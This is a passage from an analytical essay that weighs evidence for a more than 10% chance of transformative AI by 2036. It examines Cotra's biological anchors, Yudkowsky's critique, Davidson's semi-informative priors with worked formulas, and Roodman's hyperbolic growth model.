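Cotra's percentages are chances that somebody could pay for enough computation. Converting them into chances of transformative AI requires a further argument, which runs roughly as follows. Brute-force training of a giant network is a crude and very expensive way to get transformative AI. If it would work, transformative AI should arrive that way once a developer can afford it, unless somebody has already found a cheaper way. The date when brute-force training becomes affordable is therefore a "soft upper bound" on the date of arrival.

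This suits the 2036 claim because a latest date for the technology amounts to a minimum probability for any given year, and "more than 10%" is a minimum. It also means that Karnofsky doesn't have to expect anyone to take the brute-force route. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says he thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI that way. He expects narrow systems to make money first, bringing in funding and data from everyday use, until some combination of broader systems can automate enough of science without a single giant training run.

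But the bound depends on three assumptions, all of which critics have disputed: that the brute-force route works, that Cotra's estimates of what it needs are not far too low, and that everything else it needs will be ready by the time the computation is.

Besides buying chips, a developer has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the network an enormous number of tries at the task that matters, which Karnofsky concedes may be prohibitively difficult. Even plain text might run short. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader points out that the median transformative model in Bio Anchors needs 22 trillion data points, while one estimate of all the public text available for training was 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Research published in 2022 increased the expected shortfall by showing that data should grow in proportion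 to the number of parameters, rather than to that number raised to the power 0.8. Developers can partly get round the problem with audio, video and human feedback, or by using more computation on less data, but this is harder when each data point is a month-long research project.

A reader of Cotra's original post replied that her framework can account for this objection. Anyone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in gathering data. The framework does allow this, but the 18% figure comes from Cotra's own inputs, so the objection still applies to it.

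She expected the calculation to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, because a few years might not be enough to assemble data or satisfy regulators even if the computation was affordable. She expected it to underestimate the chance in the long term, because researchers would probably have found some quite different path by then. Karnofsky summarizes her view as too aggressive for the next few years, too conservative more than 50 years out, and most useful in between. When she wrote, 2036 was 16 years away, which is within that middle period but much closer to the years for which the calculation is too aggressive.

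So the bound is weakest for the years that matter to the 2036 claim. Suppose the chance of enough computation by 2036 is 18%, leaving aside cheaper routes. The chance of transformative AI by then is above 10% only if everything else is also ready by 2036 in more than 56% of the cases where there is enough computation. In many of those cases, the computation would become affordable only in the last few years before 2036. I don't think 56% is absurd, and cheaper routes would add something, but an 18% estimate supports the 10% claim by a smaller margin than it first appears to.

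The other objection is that the architecture might not work at any scale. Karnofsky says the argument he hears most often is that people reason in ways no current kind of AI can match, however large the network, because AI only recognises patterns and doesn't truly understand. He thinks this could be right but wouldn't bet on it. He suggests that true understanding might just be very good pattern recognition, and finds that people who draw the distinction have a poor record of predicting what AI will find hard. He adds that Bio Anchors would be too aggressive only if the missing breakthroughs were more than researchers could manage in the coming decades, given the money and talent entering the field.

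This is a good defence of Karnofsky's estimate of 50% by 2060, but a much weaker defence of any estimate for 2036. He seems to agree. He calls transformative AI by 2036 "plausible and concretely imaginable" but notes that every case he has heard for it depends on several uncertain developments all happening, and that 15 years may be too short to build the right data and training environments. He still puts the probability at 10% or more. He could sympathise with someone who said 40 or 50%, but not with someone who said less than 10%. Cotra's range went down to 2%, so he was ruling out figures she had considered defensible.

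### How long do the attempts have to be?

Karnofsky reports that the outside technical experts who reviewed the draft disagreed most about the length of the attempts, and that some thought Cotra was much too cautious. They believed that the most important tasks, and perhaps all tasks, would fall at the low end of her range.

The dispute is about whether long tasks break down into short ones. Writing an essay takes hours, and giving a network a million attempts at whole essays would be very expensive. It could instead make a million attempts at reading a half-finished essay and adding one good sentence. If it learned to do that well, it could write an essay by repeating the step, without having trained on a whole one. Research may also be a long chain of small steps, each of which an expert could judge immediately. Or it may depend on choosing a direction that produces results a year later,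 which no amount of practice at single steps would teach.

The probability for 2036 depends almost entirely on the horizon length, which Cotra named as her largest source of uncertainty and which ranges over a factor of a billion. In the worked example, someone who put all their weight on short horizons would get about 50%, while someone who put it all on long horizons would get close to zero. Those figures are near the two ends of the range Cotra considered defensible.

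Karnofsky agreed with the reviewers who wanted shorter attempts. He thought the treatment of task length was "definitely erring in a conservative direction" and that the whole report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive. But he also wanted to be cautious about such an unusual claim, and the two adjustments roughly cancelled, leaving his own dates close to Cotra's. For example, he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which he would normally translate into a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% out of caution. This approach is reasonable for such a strange question, but it makes the final percentages depend partly on temperament.

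### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, attacked the entire method. He wrote much of the critique as a dialogue between himself and an imagined Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky's central argument is that brains, evolution and human engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needed can't be used to predict the amount another will need. He compared this to energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will match it in the year when computers can draw 20 watts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020, when machines would match the brain's computing power. In Yudkowsky's view, Moravec could have been right about the biology and still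 wrong about the date, because he did not know what people would be able to achieve with a given amount of computation. He thought Cotra's forecast had the same problem. He expected real AI to come from a method that nobody yet knew, so her figures for parameters and training data might describe properties that the first successful design would not have.

He also rejected the soft upper bound. The cost of the brute-force route can set a latest date only if the route works, and he suspected it didn't. He expected that a GPT design scaled up to the size of a brain and trained in the usual way would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

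Yudkowsky also cited Platt's Law, a half-serious rule he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that any forecast of strong AI will put it thirty years away. Cotra published in 2020 with a median of 2050, and Yudkowsky took the match as a sign that a calculation with so many adjustable inputs had produced the answer people always find comfortable. He expected AI sooner than that, so he was not accusing Open Philanthropy of alarmism.

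Karnofsky's reply, later the same month, drew on the post on bounding he had published shortly before the critique. He said most of the critique targeted an assumption Cotra hadn't made. She explicitly allowed for other routes, and a better one would only bring the date forward. He also disagreed outright about whether the brute-force route works. He thought something not too far from the GPT design was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. He would take an analysis based on the brain's 20 watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as its power use rose and had begun to match insects at about the power an insect uses. He thought something like that was true of computation.

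He responded to Platt's Law by noting that his own median was 40 years away, not 30, and that people he knew had read the same report and arrived at 15 years or less, so it did not lead everyone to the same date. He also thought past forecasts fit the law poorly. He added that Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020 would be impressively close for a technology with no roadmap if transformative AI comes around 2060, or sooner, as Yudkowsky believed.

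The last point doesn't fully answer the charge that Cotra adjusted her inputs until the result looked sensible, because she could have done so even if Moravec was nearly right. Karnofsky's defence of the bound is stronger, because Yudkowsky offered little reason to be confident that scaling would fail. But Karnofsky also agreed that Bio Anchors gives people who already expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. If the report is mainly a tool for persuading people who assume nothing will happen, then the 18% figure is less meaningful than its precision suggests, and "at least 10%" rests largely on Karnofsky's sense of what would surprise him.

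### The inputs checked in 2026

By early 2026, researchers could check Cotra's forecast of how much computation developers could afford against more than five years of data. No one had trained a model that people generally agreed was transformative, so researchers couldn't check her estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires in the same way.

Alexander's retrospective relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions of a later model by Davidson that extended Cotra's. Spending on AI and the price of computation were close to the forecast, which Alexander calls impressive given the size of the data centres that companies went on to build. Cotra had left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she had improving by about 30% a year, while the measured rate was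 about 200%. Overall, effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6, and algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, which means the computation needed halved every 16 months, or efficiency grew about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a transformative task that doesn't exist yet. More of the error in her estimate came from the paper's figure than from her adjustment. Alexander's explanation is that gains come more slowly on an easy task like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, than at the frontier.

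Cotra had warned in the report that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted this in passing in an early critique, but mainly objected that the whole forecast assumed Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the power of chips, would continue. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research came closer to the problem. He guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, and objected that she had used single fixed values for such rates instead of ranges. This made the forecast too confident, so it gave less than a 10% chance to the dates that many people now consider most likely.

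The error made the forecast too late, so the probability it gave for 2036 was too low. In the worked example, growth of 10.7 times a year reaches $10^{32}$ FLOP in about 2029 instead of 2036, and reaches the medium-horizon estimate of $3 \times 10^{34}$ about two years after that. Similarly, Davidson's model gave 2030 for AGI when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers. Cotra's reason for caution still applies, because Epoch AI measured progress on tasks that current models do, and nobody knows whether efficiency on a transformative task has improved as fast.

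Alexander also tries to check how long the attempts in training must be, using measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. He reasons that the shortest horizon is ruled out because systems already manage most tasks that take people seconds and are moving through those that take hours. I doubt that this follows, because METR measures what a finished system can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the attempts a system needs in training. Systems that learned mostly by predicting the next word now complete hour-long tasks, which is, if anything, evidence for the reviewers who thought training on short attempts could achieve a lot (although developers now train on longer tasks as well). I am more confident in Alexander's other observation, that the high and low hypotheses nearly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-like network with attempts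 of hours to days would hardly change the result.

Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. The scaling laws have mostly held, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone found a replacement, and Alexander thinks he was basically right about the date.

A reply published that February, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, gives Yudkowsky more credit. It points to test-time compute, the extra computation a trained model uses to work through a problem. Earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times more training computation than the last. GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. This looks like the kind of change in how AI progresses that a forecast of training computation would miss. A commenter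 answers that the gain was largely a one-off, because long bouts of reasoning soon cost more than hiring a person.

The same reply objects to averaging the hypotheses at all. When an estimate multiplies five numbers, each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is usually within a factor of five of the truth. Errors don't cancel this way when a hypothesis is irrelevant to the question, as the evolution estimate seems to be, since it is mostly a count of computation in worms. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it barely affects the 2036 figure, because the evolution hypothesis contributes almost nothing by that date. Dropping it and redistributing its weight among the other hypotheses would raise the figure from 18% to about 20%.

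A problem with Cotra's allowance for inefficiency may be more serious. She estimated that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by looking at how other inventions compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays an objection from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have come out much the same in 2000 or 2040, so they reveal very little about how good the algorithms of 2020 were. Alexander had not heard the objection before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

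## Semi-informative priors: what past failure alone implies

Bio Anchors relies on figures for brains, algorithms and budgets, and critics can dispute every one of them. Davidson tried to find out how much a forecaster could say without any such figures. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year since, this person has been told only how much effort researchers have put in and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should have given, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

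A prior is a probability formed before looking at the main evidence. Davidson's is "semi-informative" because it draws on general knowledge of how long research takes, but not on what AI systems can do.

### Laplace and the sunrise

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the last $N$ days. Taking the share of days with a sunrise gives 100%, which is far too confident if $N$ is three. Laplace supposed instead that every day has the same chance of a sunrise, that nobody knows this chance, and that at the outset every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $N$ sunrises, the chance of another is then

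$$\frac{N+1}{N+2}$$

This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the start of the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of sunrises in the longer record. Davidson calls such imaginary observations "virtual" successes and failures.

For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and all 64 trials from 1956 to 2020 failed. By Laplace's rule, the next year fails with probability 65/66, the year after that with probability 66/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years up to the end of 2036 fail is

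$$\frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \cdots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 0.80$$

which leaves about 20% for AGI. (Davidson's printed product runs one factor further, to 81/82, but rounds to the same answer.)

That is twice Karnofsky's threshold, but Davidson rejects it. Laplace's rule begins at even odds, so in 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Anyone who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have started much lower, and the rule's estimate is still too high after 64 years of failure because it started so high. The estimate for the first ten years also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials.

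### A lower starting point

Davidson's remedy is to keep the method and change where it starts. He replaces Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability $f$, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. With one virtual success, this means adding $1/f - 1$ virtual failures, so that successes make up a share $f$ of the imaginary record. After $n$ real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

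$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

To get the chance of success within $m$ further trials, multiply the chances that each of them fails and subtract from one. As in the sunrise calculation, nearly everything cancels:

$$P = 1 - \frac{1/f - 1 + n}{1/f - 1 + n + m} = \frac{m}{1/f - 1 + n + m}$$

With $n = 64$ and $m = 16$, the formula reproduces Davidson's published figures. The last column below gives the chance of success in the first 16 years, as it would have been estimated in 1956.

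| First-trial probability | Calculation | AGI by 2036, after 64 failures | AGI in the first 16 years, seen from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 16/81 | 20% | 94% |
| 1/100 | 16/179 | 8.9% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 16/379 | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 16/1079 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Six decades of failure greatly reduce Laplace's forecast but take less than a percentage point off the forecast of someone who began at 1/300. With one virtual success, $1/f - 1$ is also the median wait, so this person thought from the start that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years, and would hardly be surprised not to have it after 64. Davidson concludes that the failure so far can't by itself justify a probability much below 5%. Anyone who goes lower without using evidence about AI itself must have expected at the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

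The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the less each failure lowers the estimate. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, a hundred failures cut it to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/300 with half of one, and only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson thought the estimate reacted too little with ten and preferred values between a half and one. Within that range the choice makes little difference. At $f = 1/300$, half a virtual success gives a 3.6% chance by 2036, and one gives 4.2%.

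### Choosing the first-trial probability

Nobody can measure $f$, so Davidson looked for groups of cases that AGI resembles, which forecasters call reference classes.

| Reference class | What he took from it | Implied first-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven examples of success, with a median of 75 years to completion | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 |
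| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | If there are ten, fewer than 0.5 should succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settle an open one with a chance of about 1/170 a year | About 1/170 |

He gave most weight to the first class, because AI is a serious field with AGI as one of its aims. But that class lists successes and leaves out the fields that tried and failed. His cautious estimate allows for this, and gives AGI a 25% chance in the first hundred years of effort. He considered the conjectures the least relevant class, though they have the best data. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 with a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher", and called all four arguments fairly weak. Counting calendar years, the best guess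 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, and the range gives about 1.5% to 9%.

### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when tens of thousands did. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial.

The first is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, meaning all the years of work that AI researchers have ever done. He uses percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. If each single researcher-year were a trial, a field growing exponentially would pack most of the probability into a period of about 20 years, which is much more confident than he was. He also derives the definition from an economic model of research:

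$$\dot{A} = \delta L A^{\phi}$$

$A$ is the level of AI technology, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it rises, $L$ is the number of researchers, $\delta$ is a constant, and $\phi$ measures how much earlier progress helps or hinders later work. If $\phi$ is below 1, as economic data suggest, then $A$ is proportional to a fixed power of total researcher-years, so each 1% increase in total researcher-years brings the same percentage improvement in technology. If each such improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then so does each 1% increase in total researcher-years.

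Davidson wanted a field of typical growth to get the same answer as before. American research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so he chose the first-trial probability to match the calendar-year result at that rate. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that pace, AI gets through roughly two and a half years of ordinary growth in each calendar year, and the formula becomes

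$$\frac{2.5 \times 16}{299 + 2.5 \times 80} = \frac{40}{499} \approx 8\%$$

This agrees with his central estimate for researcher-years.

His other definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. The count starts from the amount one dollar would buy in 1956 and had reached the amount used to train GPT-3 by 2020. He expected the price of computation to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and spending on the largest training run to reach between \$100 million and \$100 billion.

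He set the first-trial probability for computation in four ways, three of which borrow biological comparisons from Bio Anchors. One of them supposes that AGI needs at least $10^{21}$ FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized program for two weeks of debugging, and has an even chance of arriving by $10^{41}$, the estimate for evolution. If each factor of ten is a trial, the even chance comes after 20 trials, so $1/f - 1$ is 20. GPT-3 had used up about 2.5 trials. By 2036 there would be 3.3 more with low spending or 6.3 more with high spending:

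$$\frac{3.3}{20 + 2.5 + 3.3} \approx 13\% \qquad \frac{6.3}{20 + 2.5 + 6.3} \approx 22\%$$

Averaging the four methods and the two levels of spending gives 15%.

When an input grows fast, so many trials accumulate that the initial scepticism, $1/f - 1$, is only a small part of the denominator. The estimate then depends mostly on the share of all trials up to 2036 that is still to come. The last column of the next table counts trials only from about 2000, which removes most of the failures.

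| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine them, Davidson gave each definition 30% of the initial weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version under which AGI was likely before 2020, since it had not arrived. This gives his central estimate of 8% by 2036. His low estimate of 1% starts from $f = 1/1000$, leaves out computation and gives a 20% weight to impossibility. His high estimate of 18% starts from $f = 1/100$, puts 80% of the weight on researchers and computation, and mostly starts counting from a late date. He says he chose the weights by intuition.

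### Why eight percent helped a claim of more than ten

Davidson's 8% is too low on its own to support the claim of a more than 10% chance by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to his report, shows his central forecast not reaching 10% until about 2044.

Karnofsky used the estimate to judge how much other evidence he needed. Someone who ignores everything about AI systems already gets 8%, so evidence about those systems has to raise the probability only slightly to reach 10%. A probability of 8% is odds of about 0.087 to 1, and 10% is about 0.111 to 1, so by Bayes' rule the evidence needs to be only about 1.3 times as likely if AGI comes by 2036 as if it doesn't. A survey of researchers or a calculation like Cotra's could be quite unreliable and still be that strong.

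This is a sound use of a prior, but it depends heavily on the 8%. Raising the calendar-year figure of 4% to 10% would take evidence that is 2.7 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, and raising Davidson's low estimate of 1% to 10% would take evidence that is 11 times as likely. The forecast for 2100 also takes stronger evidence, because raising Davidson's central estimate of 20% to Karnofsky's two thirds requires evidence that is eight times as likely if AGI arrives this century as if it doesn't.

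The isolated forecaster doesn't know that the AI of 2020 was nowhere near doing every cognitive task, so the model gives too much probability to the next few years. Most readers in 2021 would have wanted to correct for this. Davidson suggests that anyone who feels able to rule out AGI before 2025 should treat those years as further failures. His central estimate for 2036 then falls from 8% to 4.6%. To raise that to 10%, the evidence has to be 2.3 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, rather than 1.3 times. A defender of Karnofsky can answer that this correction already brings in evidence about AI, and that it is unfair to admit the discouraging part while leaving out the rapid progress. That is reasonable, but it implies that an informed person should not have started at 8% and then adjusted upward.

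Because AGI is harder to achieve than PASTA, a prior for transformative AI ought to be higher than one for AGI. However, Davidson warns that his judgements about reference classes are too coarse to reflect a small change in the definition, so we can't use the method to estimate how much higher.

### Research as a run of coin tosses

The formula treats each year as a toss of the same coin, whose bias is unknown. But real research builds on earlier work, so nobody could have built AGI in 1957. The model nonetheless makes that first year the most likely one for AGI to arrive.

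Davidson replied to each of the three published reviews of the report, and he answered this objection at most length in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He argues that the tosses are dispensable. The only thing that matters is the resulting curve, which spreads probability over the total effort AGI might need. Most sensible curves that agree on the chance of AGI in the first hundred years should agree within a factor of two on the chance from 2020 to 2036. He tested this with a model in which AGI requires several independent tasks. With the hundred-year chance held at 25%, the model gives 4.2% by 2036 for one task, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. The figure rises because the model moves probability from the early years, when success was impossible, to later ones. He concedes that the general argument is not conclusive.

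The defence works only for a forecaster who has no idea how many of the tasks remain. Suppose an expert can name three independent problems that researchers have worked on since 1956 without solving any. Even with Laplace's generous starting point, each has a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, and the chance that all three will be is 0.8%. So the main disagreement is about how many separate obstacles are left, which is the question behind the 2016 list of core open problems. The semi-informative prior can't settle this disagreement because it excludes that kind of knowledge by design.

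A commenter on the forum version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* accepts the sequence of trials as a rough model but objects to the first-trial probability. The commenter argues that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined, has no sensible probability, and tells us nothing about later trials, which makes the whole prior "useless". Davidson doesn't need to identify a first trial, because he can specify $f$ by the chance of success over a long period, such as 25% in a century. If he then divides the century into months instead of years, the first-trial probability shrinks, the number of trials grows, and the forecast stays the same. It is harder to answer someone who doubts that anybody in 1956 could have given a sensible chance for the first century of research, because the mathematics only derives a forecast from that guess.

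Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who studies reasoning about uncertainty, made a related criticism in his review. We assign heads a probability of one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias, though we know far more about the first. This made him uncomfortable with using a single probability measure for AGI, and he did not think that Davidson's averaging over several priors fully dealt with the problem. He also called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive. When a reader later presented the reviews as strongly negative, Davidson replied that in the passages the reader cited, the reviewers were objecting to excessive precision and the use of a single measure, not saying whether his estimate was too high or too low. Halpern's point matters a good deal for Karnofsky's purpose, because a burden of proof that could be anywhere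 from 1.3 to 11 is quite different from one known to be 1.3.

### When the count begins, and what AGI resembles

The starting date matters less than one might expect. With calendar years and $f = 1/300$, Davidson gets 4.8% by counting from 2000, when a machine with roughly a brain's computing power first cost about a billion dollars. He gets 4.1% from 1945, the date of the first digital computer, and 2.3% from 1650, around when philosophers began trying to describe rational thought as a system of symbols.

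Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers the figure to 0.2% if a year in the Stone Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern ones, and the figure returns to about 3%. Late starting dates matter more under his other definitions. At the high end for researcher-years, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the result from 15% to 25%.

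The reference classes matter much more. Reviewers suggested several others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, difficult business problems, and the time from an idea to a working machine. In the last class, the result depends heavily on which invention one picks, so a single comparison settles little. Computers took about a century to get from Charles Babbage's designs to Alan Turing's work, which suggests a first-trial probability near 1/100 and about a 9% chance by 2036. Flight took more than two thousand years from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, which suggests a first-trial probability below 1/2000 and a chance below 1%. Davidson said he was unsure what the suggested classes would imply if someone worked them through.

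A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's forum post about the report, pointed out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in the same reference classes, such as extending life indefinitely, reading minds, or forecasting accurately ten years ahead. If each of them also had an 8% chance by 2036, we should expect a startling number of breakthroughs. Davidson had anticipated this problem, and his second reference class caps $f$ at 1/100 because of it, though he put very little faith in the exact number. He also argues that wilder ambitions deserve a lower starting chance, an earlier starting date, or a higher chance of being impossible. That argument is convincing for alchemy but less so for longevity, which has serious researchers. He proposed checking the method against technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but did not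 do so.

An argument in another comment on the same forum post would raise the prior. If the number of people thinking about AGI grows exponentially until AGI arrives, a randomly chosen one of them probably lives near the end of that period, and the typical person is only one doubling away from AGI. At 11% growth a year, the number doubles in about seven years, so this would have implied even odds of AGI by about 2028. But anyone in a field growing at that rate could have made the same argument in 1970 or 1990 and been wrong, so it is hard to give it much weight.

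### How uninformed is a count of computation?

Davidson bars his isolated forecaster from using evidence such as estimates of how much computation AGI would require. But three of his four computation-based methods use these estimates, including Carlsmith's for the brain and Cotra's for evolution. He admits that this "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report", and kept the methods because their results were broadly similar to those from his other methods.

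Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed a draft, opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that set out their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them, so that readers have to dig. An appendix to Davidson's report shows how he divided the 30% weight on computation in his central estimate. He gave only 5 points to the method that avoids biology, 10 to a comparison with the computation in a human lifetime, and 15 to the comparison with evolution.

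The evolutionary version doesn't start counting failures until a training run uses $10^{21}$ FLOP, which happened only shortly before 2020, so it discards nearly all the failures the method was meant to use. Its high result comes from an assumption about how much computation AGI needs. If all the computation-based versions are removed and Davidson's other weights are kept in proportion, the estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to about 5% (arithmetic from his published inputs). The lower figure better reflects what past failure and growing effort imply by themselves. The other three percentage points come from assumptions that Bio Anchors shares, so a reader who raises the 8% because of Bio Anchors is partly counting the same evidence twice.

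To compare research with computation, the method that avoids biology uses the same AlexNet measurement as Cotra, which Davidson read as making one doubling of research effort worth about five doublings of computation. That measurement proved too low. Faster algorithms bring Cotra's date forward, but they lower the probability here because they make computation less important relative to research and so reduce the number of effective trials. If one doubling of research effort is worth ten doublings of computation instead of five, the result falls from 7–13% to 4–8%. The central 8% would hardly change, since this method has such a small weight.

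### The ten years left

If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will have 70 past failures and ten remaining trials up to 2036. The total is still 80 trials, so the denominator stays the same and every figure falls to ten sixteenths of its old value. The figures in the last column are calculated from the formula, and Davidson did not publish them.

| First-trial probability | From the end of 2020 | From the end of 2026 |
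|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

As the deadline approaches, the same claim therefore requires stronger evidence from elsewhere. Raising the probability from 4.2% to 10% required evidence about AI that was 2.5 times as likely in a world with AGI by 2036 as in a world without it. Raising it from 2.6% to 10% requires evidence that is about four times as likely.

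The calculation can't show whether AGI became less likely between 2020 and 2026, because the isolated forecaster has learned only that six more years passed without it. The forecaster would have lowered the estimate by the same amount whether AI had improved greatly in those years or not improved at all.

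## Economic growth and past predictions: is the claim too extreme to believe?

Davidson's prior gave AGI a fair chance before considering any evidence about AI itself, so Karnofsky needed little further evidence to support his claim. Other simple views of the world make the 2036 claim look far less likely, and someone who holds one of them will want much better evidence. Karnofsky admits that such forecasts first struck him as too wild to be true.

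He suggests that people who react this way usually have a perspective in mind, perhaps oversimplified but still relevant, that makes the claim improbable. A founder who says her company will be the next Google may have an excellent plan, but there are perhaps millions of start-ups and hardly any become Google, so her claim starts with a low probability. She has to explain what makes her company different, and the burden of proof is how good that explanation needs to be.

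Raising a probability from 1 in 1,000 to 10% requires evidence that is about 110 times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. A survey can't provide evidence that strong if its answer shifts by 77 years when the wording changes. Karnofsky therefore had to argue that no simple view justifies such a low starting probability.

The work on economic growth, the importance of this century and past predictions can show that a forecast of transformative AI is worth taking seriously, but not that transformative AI is likely. The forecast for 2036 has to rest on other evidence.

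The most concrete objection is about economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over two centuries, and Karnofsky thinks PASTA could bring growth of 100% a year or more. If such a change were near, one might expect growth to be speeding up already, but in most rich countries it has stagnated. Karnofsky replies that two centuries are a small part of economic history, and that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of it.

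### Twelve thousand years of acceleration

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with \$1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people living on \$400 each, and ends in 2019 with \$73.6 trillion. Early doublings took millennia, and the latest took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Growth was therefore faster than exponential, since an economy growing exponentially always takes the same time to double.

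A curve called a power law fits these figures remarkably well. Its exponent follows from two values that Roodman gives, \$500 trillion for 2037 and \$30.7 quadrillion for the start of 2046:

$$Y(t) \propto \frac{1}{(2047-t)^{1.8}}, \qquad \text{growth rate} \approx \frac{1.8}{2047-t}$$

On this curve, growth was about 0.3% a year in 1400 and should have been about 7% in 2021. It would reach 16% in 2036 and pass 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, around 2040. Output would become infinite in 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the model stops working beyond a certain range, though he thinks output could still become stupendously large.

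He then added randomness to the model, to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and ran 10,000 simulated futures from 2019. The median year of the explosion was again 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that the model's median for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky's table gives "2043-2065", which runs from the median to the end of that range and omits the earlier years.

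If the range has equal tails, the model implies slightly more than a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036. Karnofsky didn't cite this in support of his own figure, and he was right not to, because the model was already failing. The economy was growing at about half the rate the curve implied for 2021, and the four most recent values in Roodman's test, all since 1990, were lower than the model predicted from earlier history. The model had also underestimated growth up to 1820, 1870 and 1913. Fitted only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 5% chance of an economy as large as that of 1820.

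Roodman wanted people to read the projection loosely, as "merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century". He also recalls a cautionary example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

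### Output, people and ideas

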